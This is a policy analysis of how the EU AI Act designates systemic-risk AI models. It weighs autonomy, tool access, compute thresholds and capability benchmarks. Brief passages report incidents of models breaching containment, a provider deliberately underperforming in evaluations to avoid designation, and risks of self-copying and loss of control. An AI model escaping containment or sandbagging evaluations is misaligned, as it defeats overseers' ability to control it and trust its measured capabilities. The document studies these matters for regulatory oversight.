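# Should autonomy and tool access weigh heavily in EU designations of systemic-risk AI models?

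## How the AI Act decides which models pose systemic risk

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of its rules concern AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants, and those rules get stricter as the use gets more dangerous. A separate chapter governs the models inside such products. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many applications. Large language models are the usual example. A model becomes a system when somebody adds components such as a user interface.

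The definition contains no number, so the European Commission, which supervises these models through its AI Office, gives providers a rule of thumb in its published FAQ. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual calculations in training) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Developers typically use about that much computation to train a model with one billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model that exceeds the threshold but lacks generality can still fall outside the definition, and a model below the threshold can still qualify.

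Every provider of a general-purpose AI model must produce technical documentation, information for the companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Providers of systemic-risk models have additional duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, from its online copy of the Act, includes the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). The definition covers risks that are specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models and can spread at scale across the value chain, from the model into the products built on it. These risks must also have a significant impact on the Union market, either through the model's reach or through harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

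Article 55 adds four duties, summarised in the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack. A provider that releases its model as open source also loses the exemptions from documentation duties that other open-source providers have. These obligations fall on the model's provider. A company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the change is large, and the Commission's criterion is that the change uses more than a third of the compute used to create the original.

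### The routes in Article 51

The classification test has two alternative conditions, with a presumption attached to the first, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page (text as of 27 July 2026).

Under Article 51(1)(a), a model poses systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which evaluators are to establish with suitable technical tools, indicators and benchmarks. Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those shown by the most advanced general-purpose AI models. The standard therefore rises whenever somebody releases a more advanced model.

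Article 51(2) of the AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP of compute. *Recital 111*, one of the numbered explanations that precede the Act's articles, calls compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". It counts all compute used to improve the model before deployment, including pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Compute's reliability as a proxy is disputed, and the Commission can change the threshold. However, compute is a convenient measure because a provider can estimate it before training starts.

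A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the threshold or after it learns that the model will. In the notification, the provider may argue that its model is an exception, but the grounds are narrow. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the arguments must demonstrate that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The extra duties end if the Commission accepts the arguments, but if it rejects them, the duties apply from the day the model met the threshold.

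The second condition, in Article 51(1)(b), is designation. The Commission may decide, based on the Annex XIII criteria, that a particular model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to what point (a) describes. This is how a model below 10^25 FLOP can enter the regime in practice, since the Commission does not expect providers of models below that threshold to notify it or meet the safety and security duties unless it has designated their model. The Commission must make the case for including a model below the threshold, whereas the provider must make the case for excluding one above it. The weight given to autonomy and tool access therefore matters mainly for models below the threshold.

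(Article 52(1) contains a further power that is easy to overlook. If the Commission becomes aware of a systemic-risk model that nobody has notified, it may designate that model too, and the sentence makes no reference to Annex XIII. It looks like a remedy for providers who stay silent.)

### What Annex XIII requires, and what it leaves open

The text of Annex XIII, in the copy kept by the Future of Life Institute, has seven criteria:

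- (a) the number of parameters;
- (b) the quality or size of the data set, measured for example in tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes;
- (c) the training compute, in FLOP or through related figures such as estimated cost, time or energy consumption;
- (d) the kinds of input and output, including special ones such as biological sequences, and the state-of-the-art thresholds for high-impact capabilities in each;
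- (e) benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities, including how many tasks the model can do without additional training, how well it can learn new ones, "its level of autonomy and scalability, the tools it has access to";
- (f) whether the model has a high impact on the internal market through its reach, which the Act presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it;
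- (g) the number of registered end-users.

The Commission "shall take into account" these criteria, so a designation decision would be defective if it ignored autonomy and tools altogether or considered nothing else. The Annex does not specify how much weight each criterion should carry. It contains no scores, no ranking and no minimum number of criteria that a model must meet. Its only figure, 10,000 business users, triggers a presumption about reach, not about systemic risk as a whole. Recital 111 provides for "an overall assessment", a phrase lawyers use when they want an authority to weigh things case by case.

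The Annex and recital 111 present autonomy, scalability and tools slightly differently. The Annex lists them under point (e), as examples of what an evaluation of capabilities should include. Recital 111 lists them as sample criteria in their own right, alongside the training data, the number of users and the modalities, and omits parameters and benchmarks from that list. This difference would be only weak support for giving autonomy and tools heavy weight, because the recital introduces its list with "such as" and gives no order of importance.

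The equivalence requirement is a firmer constraint. The criteria serve only to determine whether a model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those in Article 51(1)(a), which are judged against the most advanced models. Autonomy is therefore evidence about equivalence, not a separate ground for designation. For example, a model trained on 3 × 10^24 FLOP might be able to work for hours with a browser and a code interpreter. Its autonomy would be strong evidence of equivalence if it completed long tasks about as well as the leading models do, but very little evidence if it got little done in that time.

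The drafting leaves unclear which models a candidate should be compared with. Article 51(1)(b) refers to the most advanced models, whereas recital 111 refers to capabilities or an impact equivalent to "those captured by the set threshold". The gap between these two standards widens as the best models improve and the threshold stays at 10^25, because a model can equal one that barely crosses the threshold and still trail the leaders by a wide margin. Recitals help to interpret an article but cannot override it, so the stricter comparison with the most advanced models is the safer reading, and the Commission uses it in its guidance.

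The word "impact" is also unclear, because point (a) mentions only capabilities and doesn't say what an "equivalent impact" would be equivalent to. Recital 111 suggests an answer, since it refers to "significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". On that reading, impact is mainly a matter of the user numbers in points (f) and (g), while autonomy is relevant to capabilities. The Commission could still argue that a highly autonomous model has an outsized impact with few users, but it would find little support in the text.

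The European Commission's *Recital 110* page shows more clearly how the legislators thought autonomy relates to risk. Under the recital, systemic risks "increase with model capabilities and model reach" and are "influenced by" conditions of misuse, the model's reliability, fairness and security, its level of autonomy, its access to tools, new combinations of modalities, how the provider releases it, and the possibility of removing its guardrails. Capability and reach come first, and autonomy and tool access are two of many factors that modify the risk. They clearly play a larger part in some of the dangers the recital names, including models that copy themselves or train other models, and tool use that extends to controlling physical systems or interfering with critical infrastructure. A Commission official could therefore cite the recital to emphasize autonomy in a case about loss of control,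 but not to support a general rule that autonomy outranks the other criteria.

The law therefore allows autonomy and tool use to weigh heavily in a suitable case but does not require it. The Commission considers that either one can be decisive.

### Whether systemic risk needs separate proof

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that a model must both have high-impact capabilities and pose systemic risk to be classified as a systemic-risk model. They base this on reading Article 51 together with the definition in Article 3(65). The risk must be significant, specific to those capabilities, and able to spread at scale across the value chain. Article 51 alone appears to make high-impact capabilities sufficient, since a model need only meet "any" of its conditions. They object that this reading would cover every frontier model, even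 one that posed no systemic risk because it had near-perfect guardrails.

The Commission agrees with them only in part. It accepts that a provider above the threshold may escape classification by showing that its model presents no systemic risk, but it does not accept guardrails as proof. In its view, safety measures may make a systemic risk acceptable but do not remove it, so a provider who contests the classification must show that the risk is absent even without those measures. A provider therefore probably cannot defeat a classification by pointing to limits on its model's autonomy and tool use if the model would be dangerous without them.

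The word "specific" is harder to interpret, and Hacker and colleagues consider three readings. The first covers only categories of risk that are unique to advanced models. This would exclude almost everything, because older models pose risks in the same categories, such as help with cyberattacks. The second covers any risk from a capability that advanced models have, including plain text generation, so it would include almost everything. They settle somewhat reluctantly on an intermediate reading, in which a risk is specific to high-impact capabilities if its level is significantly higher in the most advanced models than in lesser ones. An autonomous model of middling ability would then fall outside the definition if older models pose roughly the same risk, even if that risk is high.

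They think this is bad policy. Smaller models can also do widespread harm, and under a test that follows the frontier, a model can lose its classification because a competitor has released a better one, even though its own risks and uses have not changed. They think Annex XIII does not fix this, because its broader criteria still serve a definition built around the most advanced models. The criticism is a persuasive case for amending the Act. It also shows why, as long as the definition stands, giving autonomy more weight cannot by itself bring a model that is far behind the frontier into the systemic-risk category.

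### The procedure and its use up to December 2026

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts that advises the AI Office. The provider of a designated model may request reassessment no earlier than six months after the decision, and must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since then. If the Commission upholds the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, while protecting trade secrets.

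The same article lets the Commission amend Annex XIII "by specifying and updating the criteria". It would do so by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the Commission adopts itself. This power is broad enough for the Commission to define autonomy or set a method of measuring it, and arguably to state how much it should count. Parliament and the Council would have three months to object, and either could extend that period by another three. The regulation that amended much of the Act from 27 July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), preserved this power and left Articles 51, 52 and 55 and Annex XIII unchanged.

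The Commission seems in no hurry to use it. In February, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) described an internal document in which the Commission ranked its work on secondary legislation for the year. The Commission lowered the priority of some items, including the criteria for designating systemic-risk models. This is a press report on an unpublished document, but nothing the Commission has announced since contradicts it.

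By contrast, the AI Office has been able to use its enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission explains in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that it can demand information and access to a model for evaluation, require risk mitigation, impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It describes technical dialogue with providers as its first tool of choice.

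The scientific panel is almost as new. The European Commission, in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, dates the appointment of the panel's members to June 2026, so for most of the Act's life there was nobody to issue a qualified alert. The panel has 60 experts, according to the Commission's press release on the start of enforcement. In the autumn they contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which models had breached containment. At their meeting on 23 November they discussed, among other subjects, the scope of their first work on evaluations and loss of control. Both topics are relevant to point (e), though the Commission's account of the meeting mentions neither a qualified alert nor a designation.

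There is no sign in the Commission's public notices that it has designated any model under Annex XIII, and as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have published the list required by Article 52. It could conceivably have made a decision without publishing it, but no public reasoned decision shows how it would balance autonomy or tool access against the other criteria.

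## What autonomy, scalability and tool access mean for a model, and how to measure them

The AI Act does not define autonomy, scalability or tool access for models, and each of these terms in point (e) of Annex XIII has more than one plausible meaning. How dangerous a model looks can depend greatly on which meaning is used.

Autonomy can mean an ability or a permission. The ability is how far a model can pursue a task through many steps without human direction, including noticing its mistakes and trying something else, while the permission is how much a company lets the model do before a person has to approve. A bank could use a very able model but have a clerk confirm every payment, and a start-up could let a weak model answer all its customers unsupervised. Recital 12 mixes the two when it explains the word for AI systems, referring to some independence from human involvement and to a capability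 to operate without human intervention. Ability is the better reading for designation, because point (e) is about evaluating capabilities and a company can quickly change a model's permissions.

Tool access could mean at least three things: the tools that developers trained the model to use, the tools that the provider supplies with it, or any tool that somebody could attach. The phrase "the tools it has access to" most naturally describes what the provider supplies. But that reading leaves out tools the provider has never seen, which a model can operate if it has learned to call outside software in general. The widest reading would hardly distinguish one model from another, because a competent programmer can connect almost any language model to a browser, and models differ instead in how much they accomplish with it.

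Scalability could mean that many copies of a model can run at once, or that the model's results improve when it gets more computation for a task, for example to reason longer or make more attempts. The number of copies depends largely on price and hardware. Improvement with computation is closer to a property of the model, and an evaluator can measure it by plotting the success rate against the amount of computation allowed.

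A model can have any of these properties without the others. A model can work through a long mathematical proof on its own without tools. A customer-service assistant may have access to booking and payment systems but take one action per request and then wait for the customer. Thousands of copies of a translation model can run cheaply with no tools and almost no autonomy. A highly autonomous agent may cost so much per task that few people run more than one.

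### A criterion for models, applied to systems

The main difficulty with point (e) is that Annex XIII applies to models, whereas tools and much of what people call autonomy belong to the system around the model. A language model on its own turns an input into an output, so it can write a request for a web search but cannot run the search. A separate program, the scaffold, reads the request, runs the search, adds the results to the model's input and prompts it for the next step. This repeats until the model finishes the task or reaches a set limit.

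*AI Agents Under EU Law* (April 2026) classifies an agent as an AI system, not a model, and counts planning, tool invocation and autonomous execution among an agent's characteristics.

 

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* is more guarded and presents the Commission's thinking on agents as preliminary. It says that the Act has no legal definition of an agent, but that an agent typically contains at least one general-purpose AI model and typically counts as a system because it usually has an interface. It also says that a model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive. That view makes sense only if some part of autonomy belongs to the model, and the obvious candidate is the ability the model keeps when its scaffold changes.

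### One set of weights, three products

Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, below the compute threshold, and the same weights (the trained parameters) reach the public in three forms.

An assessor should test a plain chat model in a standard scaffold, record the result as its autonomy, and note separately that the provider supplies no tools. An assessor who read point (e) literally would record no tools and almost no autonomy, because the model only answers a message and waits. That would be a mistake, because the company is responsible for both the model and the chat product and could connect a browser next month without changing the model's parameters.

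Next, the company sells its own agent, which has a browser, a code interpreter and a loop that lets it work for hours. The assessor should record which tools the agent has, how much it accomplishes with them, and where a person must approve an action. Responsibility is still easy to assign because the company provides both the model and the agent. Under recital 97, the duties for models continue to apply when a provider builds its own model into its own system.

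The downloadable model is a harder case because anyone can add a scaffold to published weights, including one the company never anticipated. The one-third rule for modifications in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) sets the threshold here at 10^24 FLOP. Attaching tools uses no training compute. Even if the scaffold's developer also fine-tuned the model on examples of tool use with 10^22 FLOP, that would be only 1% of the threshold. The Commission expects most fine-tuning to stay below the threshold.

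The scaffold's developer may still have duties as the provider of an AI system. These include the ban on harmful manipulation, the transparency rules that took effect in August 2026 and, from December 2027 at the earliest, the requirements for high-risk systems if the agent qualifies as one. But none of these duties requires the developer to assess systemic risk under Article 55. The original company must do so only if the Commission designates its model.

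Point (e) should therefore record what the downloaded weights can do with tools that outsiders are likely to attach. The company could sometimes fairly object that this makes it responsible for other people's engineering. If a scaffold contains detailed instructions for one kind of cyberattack, or uses a stronger model as a tool, much of the ability comes from outside the weights. An assessor can check by keeping the scaffold fixed and swapping in other models. Most of the ability comes from the scaffold if an old model does about as well as the candidate, whereas the ability is in the weights if the old model fails and the candidate keeps up with the leading models.

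### Where the Code of Practice places autonomy and tools

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary document that providers can follow to demonstrate compliance with the Act. Its safety and security chapter treats versions with different tool access as versions of the same model. For risk assessment, "model" generally covers all the versions that together create the systemic risk, including the most advanced ones and those in wide use. Under this approach, the three products above are one model. But when a provider compares models, "model" means a single version. Designation depends on a comparison with the most advanced models, so the Commission would still have to choose which version to compare.

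An appendix lists possible sources of systemic risk and separates a model's capabilities from its "affordances", meaning what its configuration and surroundings allow it to do.

| | Among capabilities | Among affordances and other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Operating autonomously; long-horizon planning | Level of human oversight, such as the degree of autonomy |
| Tools | Using tools, including operating a computer | Access to tools, computing power or physical systems |
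| Scalability | Not listed | High-volume data processing, fast inference, running in parallel |

Autonomy and tools appear on both sides because a model needs the ability and also needs somebody to give it the opportunity. The examples for scalability fit the reading about copies and speed better than the one about improvement with more computation. This scheme is clearer than point (e), which puts everything under capabilities. But it has limited legal force for designation, because the chapter applies to providers whose models are already in the systemic-risk category, and the appendix doesn't weight its entries.

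### Fixing what the model is tested with

In 2025 the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, published several studies by outside experts on how to apply the Act's rules for models. The studies do not represent the Commission's position. In *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) ask when a model counts as general-purpose. That question comes before whether it poses systemic risk, but they face the same problem with tools. Web search gives a model information it would otherwise lack, and a calculator makes up for weak arithmetic. They conclude that policymakers may need to establish which components a model has access to during an assessment.

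Their proposed test conditions also make sense for point (e). Evaluators should specify the tools in advance, give every model the same ones, and explain how they measure the tools' contribution. Nobody should help the model during the test. Barring help doesn't by itself make the test a measure of autonomy, because a model can answer a short exam question unaided. Burden and colleagues include planning and acting in their list of 14 cognitive abilities, but not among the four they consider most relevant to generality.

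### One score from many benchmarks

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, address the systemic-risk category more directly. They propose to combine results from many benchmarks into one capability score, as follows:

1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. Standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its spread, so that benchmarks with different scales become comparable.
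3. Apply principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum of the columns along which the models differ most. They interpret this first component as general capability.
4. Use the resulting weights to calculate a score for any new model.
5. Choose a reference model on the border of the category and use its score as the threshold.

They demonstrated the method on 33 models and four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions across many subjects), GPQA-diamond (very hard expert questions), the hardest level of MATH, and HumanEval (short programming exercises). With results expressed as fractions between 0 and 1, the formula was:

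Score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they chose arbitrarily as the reference model, scored 0.99. Eight models scored higher, and Mistral Large fell just short at 0.94.

None of those four benchmarks requires a model to act through many steps with tools. In the full proposal, Hobbhahn and colleagues want at least one such agentic benchmark, and probably several. They suggest subsets of SWE-bench Verified, in which a model repairs real software, and MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks. The demonstration therefore shows that the method can rank models on exam-style ability, but not how it would treat autonomy.

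The proposal could miss a model that is much more autonomous than its exam results suggest, for two reasons. First, its score uses only the first component, which captures what the benchmarks have in common and explained 69% of the variation in the demonstration. Some of the difference between the model's autonomy and its exam results will fall into the components the score ignores. Second, the proposal saves money by testing in stages, with the agentic tests last. Under the illustrative cut-offs, a model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro drops out immediately, so a model with modest knowledge and unusual persistence might never take the agentic tests.

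The method also gives autonomy a weight almost by accident. The four benchmarks received nearly equal weights, between 23% and 26% each. If that pattern held for the full basket of six, the two agentic benchmarks would make up about a third of the score, and adding two more agentic ones would raise their share to half. Hobbhahn and colleagues offer a simpler version in which the authority may weight each benchmark by how important it considers it, which would at least make the weight of autonomy an explicit decision.

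### Measuring autonomy by the length of tasks

A more direct measure of autonomy is the time horizon, developed by the research organisation METR. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, describes it as the length of tasks that AI agents can complete autonomously with 50% reliability. Length here means the time a skilled person would need, so an agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the agent may finish them much faster.

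The time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, according to the METR research from early 2025 that Vanschoren cites. If that rate merely continued, the horizon of the best models would have grown about eightfold by December 2026, so the 2025 measurements don't reliably show what the best models can do now. The trend also affects the legal test, because a model that matched the leaders on release would have half their horizon seven months later, and evidence of equivalence based on autonomy would quickly go out of date.

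Any such score describes a model in a particular test setup. The token budget can change the score greatly, even on exam-style questions. When Hobbhahn and colleagues tested 33 models on such questions, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 came 31st because it kept running out of tokens before it submitted an answer. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model from the same company, came fifth. The researchers acknowledge that their setup for R1 was broken, but a regulator could make the same mistake with a model it is considering for designation, and long agentic tasks give a model many more chances to run out of tokens.

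The choice of scaffold depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest a basic one, with tools for running commands, running Python and editing code, because they only need to rank models. Their rule of thumb is that a benchmark should cost no more than $1,000 and take one skilled person no more than three days, so they use only 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. With so few tasks, the score of a model that solves half of them has a standard error of about seven percentage points, which is too imprecise to settle a close case.

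Samwald and colleagues expect far more of providers whose models are already in the systemic-risk category. Evaluators must work hard to elicit everything a model can do, for example by fine-tuning it or adapting its prompts, tools and computing budget. They must at least match the skill of people who might misuse the model, as well as the scaffolds and tools that customers are likely to use. At least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

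A provider that wants to avoid designation has the opposite incentive. Hobbhahn and colleagues warn that it could deliberately avoid drawing out its model's full capabilities, and that this is probably easier in agentic tests than in question-and-answer ones. They propose that the authority's result should prevail if it gets substantially better performance with the methods the provider claimed to use. When deciding on a designation, the Commission would do best to run two tests. The first would use a common scaffold and budget to compare the candidate with the leading models. The second would use the strongest setup the Commission can build to find out what the candidate can do for skilled users.

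## How well training compute identifies the most capable models

Capability evaluations need a finished model, skilled testers and weeks of work. A regulator can learn a model's training compute without any of these, and much of the case for the compute threshold rests on this convenience. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) describe compute as an "initial filter" that picks out the models that deserve attention. Closer evaluation then shows what safeguards those models need. They admit that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, and that capability evaluations would track risk better. But a first filter has to work with little effort and before there is a finished model to evaluate.

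In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) develop the argument for the Joint Research Centre. Heim co-wrote both works, so they are not independent. Their evidence that compute tracks capability comes from scaling laws, the regular improvement in a model's predictions as its training run grows. Across 231 language models, larger training runs were associated with better predictions of the next token. But compute correlates weakly with average performance over many tasks and does not reliably predict performance on any single one. It can therefore separate a frontier model from a much smaller one, but it is a poor guide to how long a model can work unaided.

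Compute is also fairly easy to check. Developers commit to a compute budget before the main training run, so they can report it in advance. An outsider can estimate the total by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the share of peak speed achieved (utilisation). For example, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips with a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second each would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days at 40% utilisation. A company that rents out the chips can supply much of this information without seeing the model. However, about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would often depend on foreign governments or on the provider's consent.

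Compute also costs money, so a compute threshold mostly spares small developers. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million. A fixed threshold gradually loses this advantage, because computation gets cheaper by a factor of about 1.35 a year. At that rate, the same training run would cost about $5 million after one year and under $4 million after two.

Erben and colleagues recommend using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track a fixed level of capability. This fits the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which shifts as the most advanced models improve, but it does not fit a fixed compute threshold. The compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. If that growth continues, two years after the leading models first reach a threshold, their successors will be trained with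 16 to 25 times that much compute.

### Where the link is loosest

Erben and colleagues acknowledge the weaknesses of training compute as a measure of capability, and several of them matter more for agents than for chatbots. The threshold ignores computation after training, such as longer reasoning and repeated attempts, and an agent that works for hours may use a great deal of it. Erben and colleagues would count such computation only when a developer makes it part of training.

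A small model can learn from synthetic data, meaning training examples that another model generated, without the larger model's training compute counting toward the small model's total. Under Recital 111, the compute used to generate the data does count. Erben and colleagues would exclude it if developers could reuse the data for other models, partly because it is hard to attribute when, for example, a developer may generate 100 answers and keep one. Frequent updates also make it unclear whether a release is a new model or a version of an old one.

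Better training methods further weaken the link between compute and capability. In one experiment that Erben and colleagues cite, a model with 1.3 billion parameters improved from 45% to 68% on a mathematics benchmark after extra training that added only about 2% to its compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after the main training run can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A fivefold gain would let a model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP perform like one trained at the threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

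Giving a model tools adds nothing to its training compute, even if the model can then do much more. Teaching it to use them does take some compute, but this can be very little. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, in which the model learned from example answers, took about 1% as much compute as pre-training.

They accept that compute thresholds would stop working if developers kept the same base models and improved them through post-training that used little compute. They saw no sign of this in 2025, and were surprised by how much of R1's compute DeepSeek had used for post-training, about 20%. A trend toward compute-heavy post-training is less damaging to the threshold than it looks, because that compute counts toward the total.

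### The compute behind an agentic model

When a developer publishes two numbers about a model, anyone can estimate its training compute:

Training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For each token, training takes about six operations per active parameter, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. This formula counts only active parameters because many models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Llama 3.1 405B uses all of its parameters, and the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for its training. A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, so the formula is accurate enough for a threshold.

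Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025 with agentic use in mind, has 32 billion active parameters, and its developers trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens:

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP

Kimi K2's estimated training compute is about 30% of the threshold and a thirteenth of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B, which is a year older. It is easy to overestimate this figure by using Kimi K2's total parameter count, about a trillion, instead of the number of parameters active for each token. That would give about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, far above the threshold.

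The calculation covers only pre-training. If post-training made up 20% of Kimi K2's total compute, as it did for DeepSeek-R1, the total would be about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Post-training and any synthetic data would have to use more than twice as much compute as pre-training to bring the model over the threshold. Estimates from chips and estimates from parameters usually agree to within a factor of two, so measurement error would not bring it over the threshold either.

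Kimi K2 shows that an agentic model can stay below the threshold, but it is old by now and doesn't show that many current ones do. A newer model with the same number of active parameters would cross the threshold only after training on about 52 trillion tokens, so a developer could improve it considerably before then.

### How many models are above the threshold

The number of models above 10^25 FLOP is uncertain, because developers seldom publish their training compute and the Commission has not published its list. Erben and colleagues projected the cumulative number for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, with estimates ranging from 25 to about 2,000. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months, which is much closer to the bottom of that range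 than to the top.

Tens of models may still be a lot for the regulator to supervise. Days before enforcement began, the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), which would be about one person per model if there were 30 or 40 models.

### The dispute over raising it

Article 51(3) (ai-act-law.eu) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of relevant developments. These developments can justify opposite changes. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold because they let developers reach a given capability with less compute. More efficient hardware lets more developers reach the threshold, which is a reason to raise it if the aim is to select only the leaders. The law firm Pinsent Masons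 described a similar choice after DeepSeek's success: lowering the threshold would reflect developers' ability to do more with fewer resources, while raising it would fit the EU's drive to reduce regulatory burdens.

Governments have mostly pushed for a higher compute threshold. Bertuzzi and Comte (2025) reported in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* that France, in a document dated 20 January 2025, asked the Commission to update the threshold, criteria and indicators by 2 August that year. By July, France and Germany wanted to raise the threshold to ease the burden on local companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a machine-learning researcher who worked on the Code of Practice, supported a revision together with a mechanism for rebutting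 the presumption. This does not show that they wanted a higher threshold, since a revision could also lower it.

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. They think the present one catches too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They also want the Commission to review the threshold twice a year, which makes sense given their own figures. If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, a tenfold increase in the threshold makes up for only about a year and a half of growth. A tenfold increase made in mid-2025 would be nearly out of date by now.

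The Commission has been slow to revise the threshold. It planned to brief member states in September 2025, and a review was among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April it had still not committed to a change, and the threshold was still 10^25 when the amended Act took effect in July. Because of the three-month objection period, even a delegated act adopted in December 2026 would not normally apply before March 2027.

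### Critics who want to rely on compute less

Some critics object to using training compute as the measure, not only to where the threshold is set. In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) argue that the threshold departs from technological neutrality, the principle that a law should not favour one technical approach over another. In their view, a simple proxy leads companies and officials to argue about FLOP counts instead of asking whether a model has dangerous capabilities, and companies may try to game the count. Amazon and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that supported the project, though they bear no responsibility for the paper.

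Their best example is distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one. The small model may inherit many of the large model's risks while its own training compute stays below the threshold. The Commission's guidelines treat the small model as part of the original model if the same provider does the distilling, but not if another company does.

Meyers and colleagues also think that the compute threshold would not meaningfully indicate whether an agent poses systemic risk. They regard an agent as a system, and believe that much of the risk depends on the goals, permissions and surroundings that its deployer chooses, so this is not an argument for giving autonomy more weight under Annex XIII. For models, they suggest that the number of users would be a more neutral threshold and harder to game. They ask the AI Office to reconsider the role of compute, which they expect to matter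 less as officials gain experience with fuller assessments.

Some in industry also support using compute. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an unsigned industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, dates from before the rules for models began to apply in August 2025. It supports compute "for now" because providers have to track it anyway and benchmarks still offer too little legal certainty. But it calls capability evaluations the best measure, and proposes them as an optional alternative to a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

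The submission lists autonomy, planning and tool use as one of six kinds of ability that benchmarks could cover, alongside others such as scientific reasoning and software engineering. The benchmarks would be used only to show that a modified model performs no better than the systemic-risk model it came from, and the submission would require this in just a majority of the relevant categories. A modified model could therefore pass even if it were much better than the original at acting autonomously.

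### What a higher threshold would leave to Annex XIII

Raising the threshold to 10^26 would remove the presumption for every model between 10^25 and 10^26, including Llama 3.1 405B, at about 4 × 10^25. The burden of proof for these models would shift from the provider to the Commission, which would usually have to make its case under Annex XIII.

Erben and colleagues argue that the threshold can be imperfect, and need not fall when smaller models become dangerous, because the Commission can designate those models individually. This argument depends on how well the designation process works. The Commission has given its work on the designation criteria a low priority, though LexisNexis said it was uncertain whether the criteria would have to wait beyond 2026. If the Commission raised the threshold before finishing that work, it could have more models to judge individually without settled criteria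 for judging them.

A higher threshold would also save less work than its supporters hope. Erben and colleagues want to reserve the regulator's limited capacity for the most capable models. But the Commission can designate a model below the threshold only if it knows what the model can do, so some of the same 36 people would have to keep testing models whose providers no longer had to notify anyone.

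## The arguments for and against giving autonomy and tool access heavy weight

In its guidance on AI agents, the European Commission states that factors like a model's level of autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in designation, citing point (e) of Annex XIII. This wording leaves open how often they would be decisive, and a factor that decides a close case may count for little in most others. The Commission also calls its regulatory thinking on agents "only preliminary". It is still acquiring the expertise to go further, including through a recent call for tenders with one lot on evaluating the safety and security of agents.

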